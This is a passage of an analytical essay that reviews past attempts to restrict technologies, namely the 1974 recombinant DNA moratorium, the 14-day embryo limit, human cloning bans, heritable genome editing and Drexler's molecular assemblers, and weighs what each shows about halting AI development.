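Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course about her plan to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object, because nobody knew whether the virus could cause cancer in people. Mertz never did the experiment, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. But in 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco to copy frog genes inside bacteria.

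On 26 July 1974 Berg and colleagues published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to pause only two kinds of experiment until an international meeting had discussed the hazards. The first was giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have. The second was joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The letter also asked scientists to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to plasmids.

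Many scientists disliked the letter, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed". Both organised the meeting that followed, so they aren't neutral witnesses, though the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. Nobody had legal power to punish violators, but informal pressure was strong. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a largely self-regulating profession that depended on public money, which funders distributed on the advice of other scientists. Anyone who ignored the letter would soon have needed a favourable review from colleagues who had respected it. The main temptation to break the moratorium was to be first with a discovery, and waiting a few months for a meeting was a fairly small sacrifice.

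About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated danger. At the "low risk" level, scientists could not suck liquid into a pipette by mouth, and had to use a safety cabinet for anything likely to create a fine spray. Some laboratories had lacked even these basic precautions. Fredrickson recalls people handling viruses on open benches and sucking up cultures with only a cotton plug for protection. More dangerous experiments needed stricter containment, and a few remained forbidden.

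The moratorium had served its purpose once such rules existed. NIH turned them into official guidelines in 1976. Every institution that took NIH money had to comply, and private companies did so voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025). Unlike the 2025 statement on superintelligence, the 1974 letter specified how the pause would end and who would meet to end it.

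NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978. Berg and Singer reported that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught them. Scientists have done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health, and Berg came to agree with the colleagues who had seen no danger. This makes recombinant DNA one of the better examples for the false-alarm argument, and finding out that the alarm was false took little sacrifice.

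The rules came under more strain when researchers were competing to develop a product. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich of UCSF was trying to clone the rat insulin gene, a step towards making human insulin in bacteria. He used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones and destroyed them only later. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists in the race "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules" (quoted in Yi).

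Boyer had meanwhile co-founded Genentech, and he found a lawful way around the guidelines. They required the highest level of laboratory containment for cloning the natural human insulin gene, because unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA might come along with it. Boyer therefore hired chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch, and Genentech had bacteria producing insulin by September 1978. This was substitution in the sense used earlier, but it was harmless because the artificial gene avoided the suspected danger as well as the rule.

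### Berg's explanation and its critics

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004), a retrospective for the Nobel Prize website, gives two main reasons for the success. The public trusted the scientists who raised the warning because they were doing the experiments themselves and had the most to lose from stopping. The scientists also settled the matter before "an entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition developed". Berg doubted that a similar meeting could resolve the disputes over embryonic stem cells or genetically modified crops, because he thought they involved too much economic self-interest and too many irreconcilable moral views.

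Fredrickson's description of the field supports part of this contrast. In 1974 most of the people who knew how to splice genes worked at universities and were funded by public grants. They had no shareholders and could discuss their worries openly without revealing a company's plans.

The scientists were less free of commercial interests than Berg's account implies. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique. The inventors were Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that Berg was horrified when he found out, a few weeks before Asilomar. Most participants did not know. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quick.

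Public spirit was not their only motive. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's statement that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Cobb likewise believes that the participants accepted rules because they expected the government to impose harsher ones otherwise. If anything, this makes the case more useful as a precedent, because it suggests that people will restrain themselves when they think the alternative is worse, and that is easier to arrange than unusual virtue.

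Another criticism is that the meeting succeeded by leaving out the hard questions. At the opening session, the biologist David Baltimore excluded the genetic engineering of people and the military uses of gene splicing. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* points out that the participants also set aside the deliberate release of modified organisms, and that genetically modified crops later caused the most bitter fights. Berg replies that these uses were still far off and that three days were barely enough to deal with the immediate danger. That seems a fair defence of the agenda. But it means that we can learn from Asilomar how to agree on laboratory safety, but not much about how to resolve a dispute over whether a technology should exist.

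Berg's claim about speed is the weakest part of his account. Fredrickson, who ran NIH during the controversy, describes about five years of hearings, draft bills and lawsuits after Asilomar. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." When a television interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he would do the same again, he said he didn't know, according to the Science History Institute's magazine *Distillations*. That leaves his points that scientists paused before an industry existed and that the pause was short. The later rules did not stop an industry from growing. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local regulation around Boston helped commercial biotechnology operate there, and the area now has the densest cluster of such companies in the world.

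### Fourteen days

A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the 14-day limit in 1984, six years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born. Parliament made it law in 1990. Researchers must stop growing an embryo after 14 days, or sooner if they see the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses the research, and working without a licence is a crime. Many other countries have adopted the limit. In some, including the United States, professional guidelines and research review committees at each institution have upheld it.

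Warnock admitted that the committee could have chosen a somewhat different number of days. She wanted a limit that nobody could argue about, because "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records", as BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her. An inspector can check a dated laboratory notebook without having to judge whether the experiment is ethical or what the scientist intends.

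For about thirty years, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab barely restricted scientists, because they couldn't keep an embryo alive that long anyway. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. The years since then are a much better test of whether scientists will obey the limit than the three decades before.

Since then, scientists have mostly asked for a later limit rather than ignoring the present one. Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021) reported that the stem cell society ISSCR dropped the fixed limit from its guidelines on 26 May 2021 in favour of case-by-case review. This did not change the law in any country. The Dutch Health Council has recommended a limit of 28 days, and BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending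 human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported that the HFEA proposed an extension in 2024. Supporters hope to learn about miscarriage and congenital disorders by studying the third and fourth weeks of development, which scientists have hardly been able to observe.

Britain is in no hurry to change the 14-day rule. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, started a review in early 2025. It convened more than 100 members of the public to discuss the rule, according to its *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026), and planned to publish its findings that summer. Scientists can meanwhile build structures from stem cells that resemble embryos, which PoliticsHome lists among the developments that have overtaken the 1990 law. These structures allow some research on early development without an embryo, so they may reduce the pressure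 to extend the limit.

A regulator asking Parliament to change the limit is very different from a laboratory breaking the law, and a 28-day limit would be just as easy to count. Still, sceptics have some grounds for saying that the rule held only until it became inconvenient, when its guardians proposed to move it. The case is encouraging for anyone who wants a limit that society can revise as it learns more, but it is a warning to those who want a permanent prohibition, because support for even a very clear line weakened within a few years of the line starting to restrict research.

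### Cloning people

Reproductive cloning of a person would use the method that produced Dolly the sheep. Scientists would put the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose nucleus has been removed, then place the resulting embryo in a womb. In therapeutic cloning, scientists create the embryo the same way but take stem cells from it instead of starting a pregnancy.

Almost every government wanted to prohibit reproductive cloning, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to do so (Arsanjani, *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*, 2017). But the negotiators disagreed about therapeutic cloning. Costa Rica, with American support, wanted to ban both, while Belgium proposed banning reproductive cloning and letting each country decide about therapeutic cloning. After more than three years they had no treaty, and on 8 March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding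 declaration against all human cloning, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 countries absent (UN News, *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning*, 2005).

The British delegate said that the Assembly had missed its chance to adopt a convention against reproductive cloning because some countries refused to accept that others might permit therapeutic cloning (Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning*). Britain and India both said that the declaration would not change their policies. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against cloning people, called the declaration "of little consequence" in *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*. The negotiators agreed on a narrow ban but lost it by pursuing a broader one, which lends some support to Kurzweil's point about granularity.

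The effective restrictions are national. In Britain a person who places a cloned embryo in a woman can go to prison for up to ten years, and Japan has a similar law. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol binds the countries that have ratified it. The United States has no federal ban, although several states have their own. A determined scientist could therefore find somewhere to try, yet there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, claimed one in 2002 but never produced evidence.

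The prohibition on human cloning has held despite large gaps in the law, so the law may not be the main reason. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a similar success rate in people would mean many miscarriages and probably some severely ill children. The technical obstacles have since shrunk, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by the same method in 2018. But very few people want a cloned child. Infertile couples can use IVF or donors, and governments gain nothing from cloned citizens.

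### He Jiankui and the embryo-editing companies

Heritable genome editing means altering the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell so that the resulting person can pass the change on to descendants. CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made this much easier in the 2010s. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore proposed a worldwide moratorium.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV. BioNews' *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes* recounts that other scientists condemned the experiment as premature, reckless and unethical, and that a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Chinese guidelines already forbade starting a pregnancy with edited embryos, but this was not a specific crime at the time, so the court convicted him of practising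 medicine illegally. China later made starting such a pregnancy a criminal offence.

He Jiankui's case shows the main weakness of the moratorium on heritable gene editing. He needed only a small team, ordinary laboratory equipment and willing patients, and the authorities acted after the babies had been born. The moratorium could not stop one ambitious person who expected fame, but it did affect what followed. He received a prison sentence instead, and nobody has credibly announced another such birth outside his experiment. One violation in a few years, followed by punishment, would be a good record for most laws.

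The pressure has since grown, and now comes from investors as well as scientists. Three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, drew attention in 2025 with plans to develop embryo editing. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, told Michigan Public (2025) that the field had been "burying our head in the sand". He said he wanted to prevent disease, while Bootstrap Bio's Chase Denecke hoped to expand people's ideas of what biotechnology is good for. Since 2015 a rider on American spending bills has kept the drug regulator from considering trials of edited embryos. Bloomberg reported that Bootstrap Bio might hold its trials in Honduras, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, which would have moved the trials abroad without stopping them.

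In May 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing, and in November they repeated the call in response to the start-ups (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). One of the organisations, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, represents companies that treat living patients with genetic changes that the patients' children do not inherit. These companies have little to gain from edited babies, and a scandal could damage their business. Companies can therefore favour a restriction when the forbidden product threatens a larger legal one.

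Two of the three start-ups have closed. Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025, and Undark (2026) reported that Manhattan Genomics had shut down in March after about four months. The reasons given were money problems and internal conflict, not action by a regulator. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, said she would start another company to do some of the same work. The third start-up, Preventive, emerged with $30 million, which is a lot for a biology laboratory but tiny by the standards of frontier AI. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* names Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in connection with Preventive's funding. It is too early to conclude that the limit on embryo editing will hold.

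### Did people give up anything they badly wanted?

A sceptic could argue that all four limits held because breaking them wasn't worth the trouble, more than because of norms or laws. Scientists paused gene splicing for seven months, before there were products to sell. Nobody sells anything that requires a 15-day-old embryo. There is hardly any market for clones, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already test their IVF embryos and choose an unaffected one. None of the limits required a government to give up an important weapon.

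The history of biological weapons supports the sceptic. The organisers of Asilomar left these weapons off the agenda, partly because the 1972 treaty already prohibited them. But the secret Soviet programme was going to use the new techniques, and the scientists the Soviet Union sent to the meeting hid their connections to it. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), Soviet molecular biologists had agreed to work on weapons in exchange for much more funding. The government saw a military advantage, the scientists saw a way to fund a neglected field, and neither the treaty, which has no verification system, nor the profession's norms stopped them.

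The change in recombinant DNA research between 1974 and 1977 is more informative than a comparison between fields, because the profession and many of the people stayed the same. Scientists observed the moratorium when they were competing mainly for discoveries. Once they were racing to make insulin, one leading laboratory broke the guidelines and another researcher redesigned his project to avoid them. This is roughly what we'd expect if compliance depends on what people have to give up.

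Still, the sceptic's explanation is incomplete. Scientists had foreseen commercial uses of gene splicing. Peter Lobban, a Stanford student, proposed in 1969 that bacteria could manufacture human hormones, and Boyer was considering insulin by 1974. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter anyway. Companies later followed the NIH guidelines even when they had no NIH grants to lose. Fear of legislation may explain this, in which case the threat of law helped the limits hold.

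The size of a market also depends partly on the restriction. Few investors will fund a product that is illegal in most countries and could put a doctor in prison. If embryo editing had been legal and respectable since 2015, there might be a large industry by now, with lobbyists to defend it. The small amount of money at stake may therefore be an effect of the limit as well as a cause of its success, and we can't separate the two with only four cases. But this explanation would be hard to apply to cloning, where demand was weak from the beginning.

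### How far the comparison with AI goes

The clearest of these limits, such as those on growing embryos past fourteen days and cloning babies, are easy to apply because they leave little room for borderline cases. People can also measure the computing power used in an AI training run, but a fixed limit would become less effective as algorithms improved. There is no recognised stage at which a model becomes a superintelligence, so a rule against building one would require somebody to predict the result of training.

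The biologists also depended on institutions that could withhold something they needed. A fertility doctor needs a medical licence and a clinic. British embryo researchers work under a licence from the HFEA, and most gene splicers in the 1970s relied on NIH grants. AI engineers need no licence to practise, and the leading companies pay for their own research. A government could create a licensing system for AI, but the industry has grown up without one.

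The largest difference between these cases and AI is commercial. Cobb concludes from Asilomar that societies have to debate a technology before it becomes a business, as scientists are now trying to do with mirror life, proposed organisms made of mirror-image molecules. He thinks it's already too late to do much about AI until the harm becomes overwhelming. That is too pessimistic about regulation in general, since export controls have already delayed some AI models, and the insulin makers followed safety rules while competing for a valuable market. But those rules governed how companies made insulin and left them free to sell it. A halt would stop AI companies from making their next product at all, and no restriction in these four cases took away something that an established industry was already counting on.

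## Molecular machines: restricting something that does not yet exist

The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 already knew how to do the experiments they gave up. Nobody has built Eric Drexler's assemblers, though people have argued since the 1980s about whether to forbid them. They still matter to the dispute over AI because Drexler made one of the first full arguments that a ban on assemblers or AI would fail. "Gray goo" is also an obvious example for anyone who thinks the fears about AI are another panic over something that will never happen.

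### How an assembler would work

Chemists usually make a new molecule by mixing ingredients and letting them collide until they react. Drexler wanted a machine, called an assembler, to position the molecules instead. Following a program, it would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the object it was building, wait for a bond to form, and fetch the next piece. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, quotes Drexler's estimate that the assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could move about fifty million times faster, so a million movements per second would be slow for it.

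Living cells already do something similar. Their ribosomes make proteins by joining amino acids in the order that a gene specifies. Drexler took this as proof that molecular machinery can manufacture things. He thought engineers could build better machinery from materials tougher than protein, and could work with substances that would poison a cell.

Even a very fast assembler would take far too long to build a car one molecule at a time, so it would first build more assemblers. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If each copy did the same, there would be about 68 billion machines after ten hours, or 36 doublings. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of raw material long before.

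This arithmetic would make goods very cheap, but it is also why people fear molecular machines. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. He also warned that artificial "plants" no more efficient than a solar panel might crowd out real ones and leave animals nothing to eat. The name "gray goo" was meant to suggest that a replicator could beat every living thing and still be less interesting than crabgrass, though he pointed out that such replicators need not be gray or gooey.

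The doubling can't go on for long, however. Robert Freitas, an engineer who studied the problem in 2000, estimated that replicators could in principle eat all living matter in about a week. But according to *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007), he also found that real ones would probably starve, burn up or grow slowly enough for people to respond. Tearing molecules apart and rebuilding them gives off heat, so a fast-growing swarm would be hot and easy to find. Freitas suggested watching for it by satellite.

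### Other things called nanotechnology

Most of what companies now sell as nanotechnology is particles, tubes and coatings, not assemblers. These materials have parts smaller than 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre) and can be unusually strong or conduct electricity in useful ways. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) lists their main dangers: people may breathe them in or absorb them through the skin, and some may pass from the blood into the brain. Because these materials can't copy themselves, regulators can deal with the dangers much as they deal with those of other chemicals.

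The molecular machines recognized by the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry are closer to Drexler's idea, but still far from it. Jean-Pierre Sauvage joined two ring-shaped molecules like links in a chain in 1983. Fraser Stoddart threaded a molecular ring onto an axle and made the ring move along it, and in 1999 Ben Feringa made a molecular motor that turns in one direction under ultraviolet light. These molecules move when chemists supply light, heat or other chemicals, but they do not build products to order or copy themselves.

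The nearest thing to a synthetic assembler may be a molecule that David Leigh's group in Manchester described in 2013. A ring travels along a track, picks up three amino acids in sequence and joins them. It takes many hours to do what a ribosome does in a fraction of a second, and its track fixes the product, so it can't be reprogrammed. These machines show that people can make molecules do mechanical work, which few chemists doubted, but they don't settle whether a general-purpose assembler is possible.

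### Drexler's argument against a ban

According to Reynolds, Drexler at first kept quiet about his idea because he feared where it might lead. He then realised that other people would think of it too, and later discovered that the physicist Richard Feynman had described the basic principle decades earlier. He decided to publish and try to steer the technology in a good direction.

In his book Drexler treats nanotechnology and advanced AI as twin dangers and considers several ways of stopping both. The first is for one country, or the democracies together, to give them up. He argues that this would be worse than giving up nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can destroy a city but can't use its bombs to police one, so a disarmed population could still resist occupation. A state with replicators or advanced AI might be able to rule or exterminate people who had neither. He also argues that because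 campaigners can stop research only in countries that tolerate them, a campaign that succeeded widely but not everywhere would be a disaster for the democracies.

Drexler found a verifiable worldwide ban more promising, but saw two obstacles. The first was defining what to ban. Nuclear weapons need particular isotopes of rare metals, which distinguishes them from other activities. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology by small steps, and ordinary computing leads to AI the same way. Each step brings medical, military or commercial benefits, so negotiators would have no natural place to draw the line. The second obstacle was inspection. Reactors and missiles are large, whereas replicators would be microscopic and AI software has no physical size. Drexler asked how anyone could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" was not close to a breakthrough.

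The only remaining option was force, which would require one power to conquer its nuclear-armed rivals and then watch the whole world forever. Others would also have to trust the conqueror not to develop the technology itself.

Drexler still wanted some restriction, a "selective, intelligently targeted delay" that would hold back particular dangers until defences were ready. He proposed that the democracies keep a comfortable lead, work on assemblers in sealed laboratories, keep the details secret at first, and use the time to build "active shields", automatic defences against hostile replicators. He also considered developing the technology jointly with the Soviet Union. This might be little harder than verifying an arms treaty, since verification would already require each side's experts to be constantly in the other's laboratories.

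The plan closely resembles the one Amodei proposed forty years later, including the lead that gives the democracies room to be careful. It also depends on a similar assumption about speed. Drexler thought that with replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal". If a breakthrough were that sudden, even a small group that evaded a ban could overwhelm everybody else. But if progress took decades and needed thousands of people, a ban that stopped most of them would buy a lot of time.

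### Guidelines, a moratorium and a world regulator

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, brought about a dozen people to Monterey, California, to write safety rules for the field. It published a version of the rules in June 2000, a few months after Joy's essay had made self-replicating machines famous. The most important rule was that nobody should build an artificial replicator that could copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Developers were also supposed to discourage evolution in self-copying systems, make replicators traceable, and share advanced tools only with people who had agreed to the guidelines.

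Jacobstein describes several ways engineers could satisfy the main rule. In a "broadcast architecture", the machine carries no instructions for copying itself and has to receive them, encrypted, from outside. In a "vitamin architecture", it depends on a substance that doesn't occur in nature. Either way, a machine that escaped would stop reproducing. Kurzweil was willing to support these restrictions because they are very narrow: they would allow the full development of molecular manufacturing and rule out only one dangerous design.

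The guidelines were not enforceable. The 2006 version included scorecards for researchers, companies and governments to rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein hoped that funders of nanotechnology research would adopt the rules, but he admits that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult". Companies selling everyday products such as stain-resistant fabric had little reason to sign a document about the catastrophic risks of self-replicating machines.

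The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that campaigns on the social effects of new technologies, wanted something stronger: a moratorium. Hughes describes it as covering all nanotechnology research until investigators had settled the safety questions and governments had dealt with the social effects. The group's own report of January 2003, *The Big Down*, asked more specifically for an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials. Either version would have reached far beyond assemblers, to products already on sale. Reynolds cites one supporter of a moratorium who conceded that the demand was useful because "it gets people's attention". In a study commissioned by Greenpeace, researchers at Imperial College London called the moratorium "unpractical and probably damaging", but warned that governments might impose one if the industry did not regulate itself.

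Reynolds, a law professor who had taken part in the Monterey workshop, gave the most detailed case against prohibition. He expected four problems:

- *Definition*: a ban on assemblers alone would permit nearly all the research leading up to them, while a broader one would catch computer chips and much of biotechnology.
- *Concealment*: researchers used computers and scanning microscopes that many laboratories built themselves, so an inspector would have no enrichment plant or unusual chemical to look for.
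- *Bureaucracy*: scientists would need approval for anything close to the forbidden area, which would slow honest research without stopping secret work.
- *Perfection*: a ban that stopped 99.999% of the research would leave a few rogue states with a monopoly, and nobody else would know how to defend against them.

Reynolds also considered letting only the military do the research, and illustrated the problem with that by telling a story from the history of nuclear secrecy. In 1953 a physicist who had left the bomb programme wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission to ask for an approved safe, because he thought the results of calculations he had been doing in his own laboratory must be highly secret. His letter caused turmoil, because he no longer had security clearance and had broken the law by doing the calculations. Reynolds preferred to follow the example of the recombinant DNA guidelines.

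The first two problems are serious, and both apply to some proposals for AI. The fourth is weaker because it assumes that the last 0.001% of researchers, working in secret, could reach the goal about as fast as the whole field working openly. In the more than twenty years since Reynolds wrote, researchers with better microscopes and no ban to evade have not produced an assembler, so a few people in hiding would hardly have done better. Jacobstein makes a similar argument using a figure of 99.99%, and cites the Soviet violation of the biological weapons treaty. But the Soviet programme was a huge state enterprise, so it is poor evidence of what a small group can achieve.

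James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, accepted that the dangers Joy described were real but held that bans "cannot and will not be implemented". He didn't think self-regulation was enough either, and wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories, monitor scientific publications and networks for warning signs, and call on sanctions or even military force against violators. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, but he wanted the new agencies to have much more intrusive powers.

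Hughes's case against bans is hard to reconcile with his case for regulation. He dismissed bans because governments and companies would not give up the benefits or open their laboratories, but his regulator would also need them to open their laboratories. He acknowledged that his proposal might sound as quixotic as relinquishment. Regulation is easier for governments to accept than a ban because they could keep the benefits while submitting to inspection, but it is no easier to verify. For AI, he thought the idea of a facility to inspect was "completely irrelevant", and that surveillance would have to extend across the world's computer networks. That view was reasonable in 2007, but it no longer fits the training of frontier models, which takes place in some of the largest industrial buildings in the world.

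### What became law

No government is known to have prohibited research on assemblers, and none adopted the Foresight guidelines as law or agreed to ETC's moratorium. The United States instead promoted nanotechnology research through the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President Bush signed in December 2003. Reynolds, writing just before the signature, put the research money it authorised at nearly $3.7 billion. The Act also told the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study the responsible development of nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into the environment, the concern known as gray goo.

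Governments did regulate nanomaterials. In 2006, Berkeley, California, began requiring companies to report their use of manufactured nanoparticles, and since 2013 the European Union has required cosmetics makers to label nanomaterials among the ingredients. These ordinary product-safety measures were never meant to stop a technology, so they provide very little evidence about whether a society can stop one.

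### Why nobody has built an assembler

The most famous argument that assemblers are impossible came from Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs. In 2001 he raised two objections, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". The first was that a chemical reaction depends on all the atoms around the place where the bond forms, so a machine that fully controlled it would have to grip many atoms at once. The grippers would not fit in the space, because they are made of atoms too. The second was that an atom would often bond to the gripper holding it and not come off.

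Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. An enzyme or ribosome brings reactive molecules together without gripping every atom, because the molecules' own structure holds most of the atoms in place. He said an assembler would do the same, using a tool with one reactive group on its tip. In an exchange of letters published in December 2003, Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't produce steel or silicon chips. He asked what the assembler would use instead. Drexler said it would use neither water nor enzymes, and that conveyors and positioning devices would bring the parts together in a dry, enclosed factory. Smalley insisted that simply pushing two molecules together wouldn't produce the intended bond without something very like an enzyme to guide them.

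Smalley made the stronger case against a universal assembler that could put any atom anywhere, but he did not show that a machine with a few well-chosen reactions could never work. Also in 2003, a Japanese team used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another back, using mechanical force alone. This was a limited form of positional control, done very slowly on one surface in extreme cold. Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* contained detailed calculations, but he had no working device.

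In 2006, a National Academies panel reviewed the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's main research programme in the field. The panel accepted that theoretical calculations were possible, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions molecular machines would achieve, how fast they would run, how many errors they would make or how efficient they would be. It recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to real systems. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that later considered funding work in this area, described itself as highly uncertain, partly because experts still disagreed about whether the technology was feasible.

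Drexler's supporters offer a different explanation, that nobody seriously tried. The Initiative has spent tens of billions of dollars since 2001, nearly all of it on materials, electronics and medicine. An early version of the 2003 Act would have ordered a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final text replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without any programmed arm. By 2015, people often used the word "nanotechnology" for work substantially unrelated to Drexler's idea, according to notes of a conversation with him that Open Philanthropy (2015) published.

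Assemblers received some funding, though very little. A Texas businessman founded the company Zyvex in 1997 with the stated aim of building one, but it ended up selling microscope tools and materials. In 2008 a British research council funded a team at the University of Nottingham to test whether a microscope tip could build diamond as Freitas and a colleague had calculated. The team learned to flip pairs of atoms on a silicon surface but did not build diamond. Reynolds mentions a well-funded Japanese programme that started before the American one, and Jacobstein pointed to China's. If American politics had been the main obstacle, we might expect the work to have moved abroad, as some stem cell research did. It doesn't seem to have moved, which suggests that assemblers are very hard to make and that most funders could see this.

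There is hardly any evidence that restraint explains why molecular manufacturing does not yet exist. The clearest instance of restraint is Drexler's early silence, which he later abandoned. The Foresight guidelines allowed every step towards molecular manufacturing except free-living replicators, which nobody could build. No laboratory is known to have given up a promising project because of the guidelines.

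Fear of assemblers may have slowed their development by reducing funding, without anyone setting out to restrict them. Smalley complained that Drexler and his circle had frightened children with stories of monsters, and people promoting a new federal programme had good reason to avoid a theory that included the end of the world. They may have steered grants away from assemblers for that reason. But officials may also have avoided Drexler's ideas because chemists told them they wouldn't work. We don't have the evidence to tell how much each reason mattered.

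The implications for AI depend heavily on which explanation is right. If assemblers are physically impossible, no restriction on them could have succeeded or failed, and the case is irrelevant. If they are possible but nobody paid for them, the case shows that an imaginable technology can go undeveloped for decades without a law against it. That would count against the idea that whatever can be built will be built. But it would do little to support the precedent argument, because funders were choosing what looked most promising, and AI looks extremely promising to its current funders. Assemblers would be a true precedent for a halt only if scientists held back because of the danger, and that explanation has the least support.

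Molecular machines don't provide historical evidence for the futility argument either. Drexler, Reynolds and Hughes all predicted that a ban would fail, and their reasons deserve an answer, but no country tried one. The prediction has been repeated for forty years without being tested.

### Was gray goo a false alarm?

Freitas and Merkle (2004) report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that writers have worried about self-replicating machines in every decade since the 1910s. No such machine has yet escaped and consumed anything around it. This long record of apparently mistaken worries seems to strongly support the false-alarm argument.

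In June 2004 Drexler himself seemed to agree. He and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small research group, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in an Institute of Physics journal. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported that the paper "admits that self-replicating machines are not vital" for large-scale molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented the paper as a scientific answer to an overactive fear.

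The paper separates cheap production from self-copying devices, which the 1986 book had tied together. Cheap production requires a manufacturing system that can expand quickly, but the system doesn't need to include a single device that carries its own instructions, finds its own fuel and copies itself. A factory can make the parts for a second factory, just as machine tools make the parts for more machine tools. Jacobstein describes a design by Ralph Merkle, another of the workshop's participants, in which tiny machines join molecules into small blocks and larger machines join these into bigger ones until the product is finished. Each machine is bolted in place, does one job and would not work if removed.

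So developers could have the benefit without the feature that frightened people. This does not show that molecular manufacturing would be safe. Someone could still build a free-living replicator on purpose, though with considerable difficulty, and Jacobstein thought the main risk lay in what the factories might make, such as enormous quantities of cheap and very strong weapons. Drexler and Phoenix also had a motive to reassure people, because fear of gray goo had hurt the reputation of the field they were defending. Their reasoning still seems sound, since nobody has explained why a factory would need machines that can live in the wild.

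The absence of a disaster is evidence about danger only if people have done the dangerous thing. We know from the long safe record of gene splicing that the first fears about it were exaggerated. But nobody has ever run an assembler, so the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the original warning was foolish. We have no more experience of the dangers of assemblers than we had in 1986, and people have changed their minds because of analysis.

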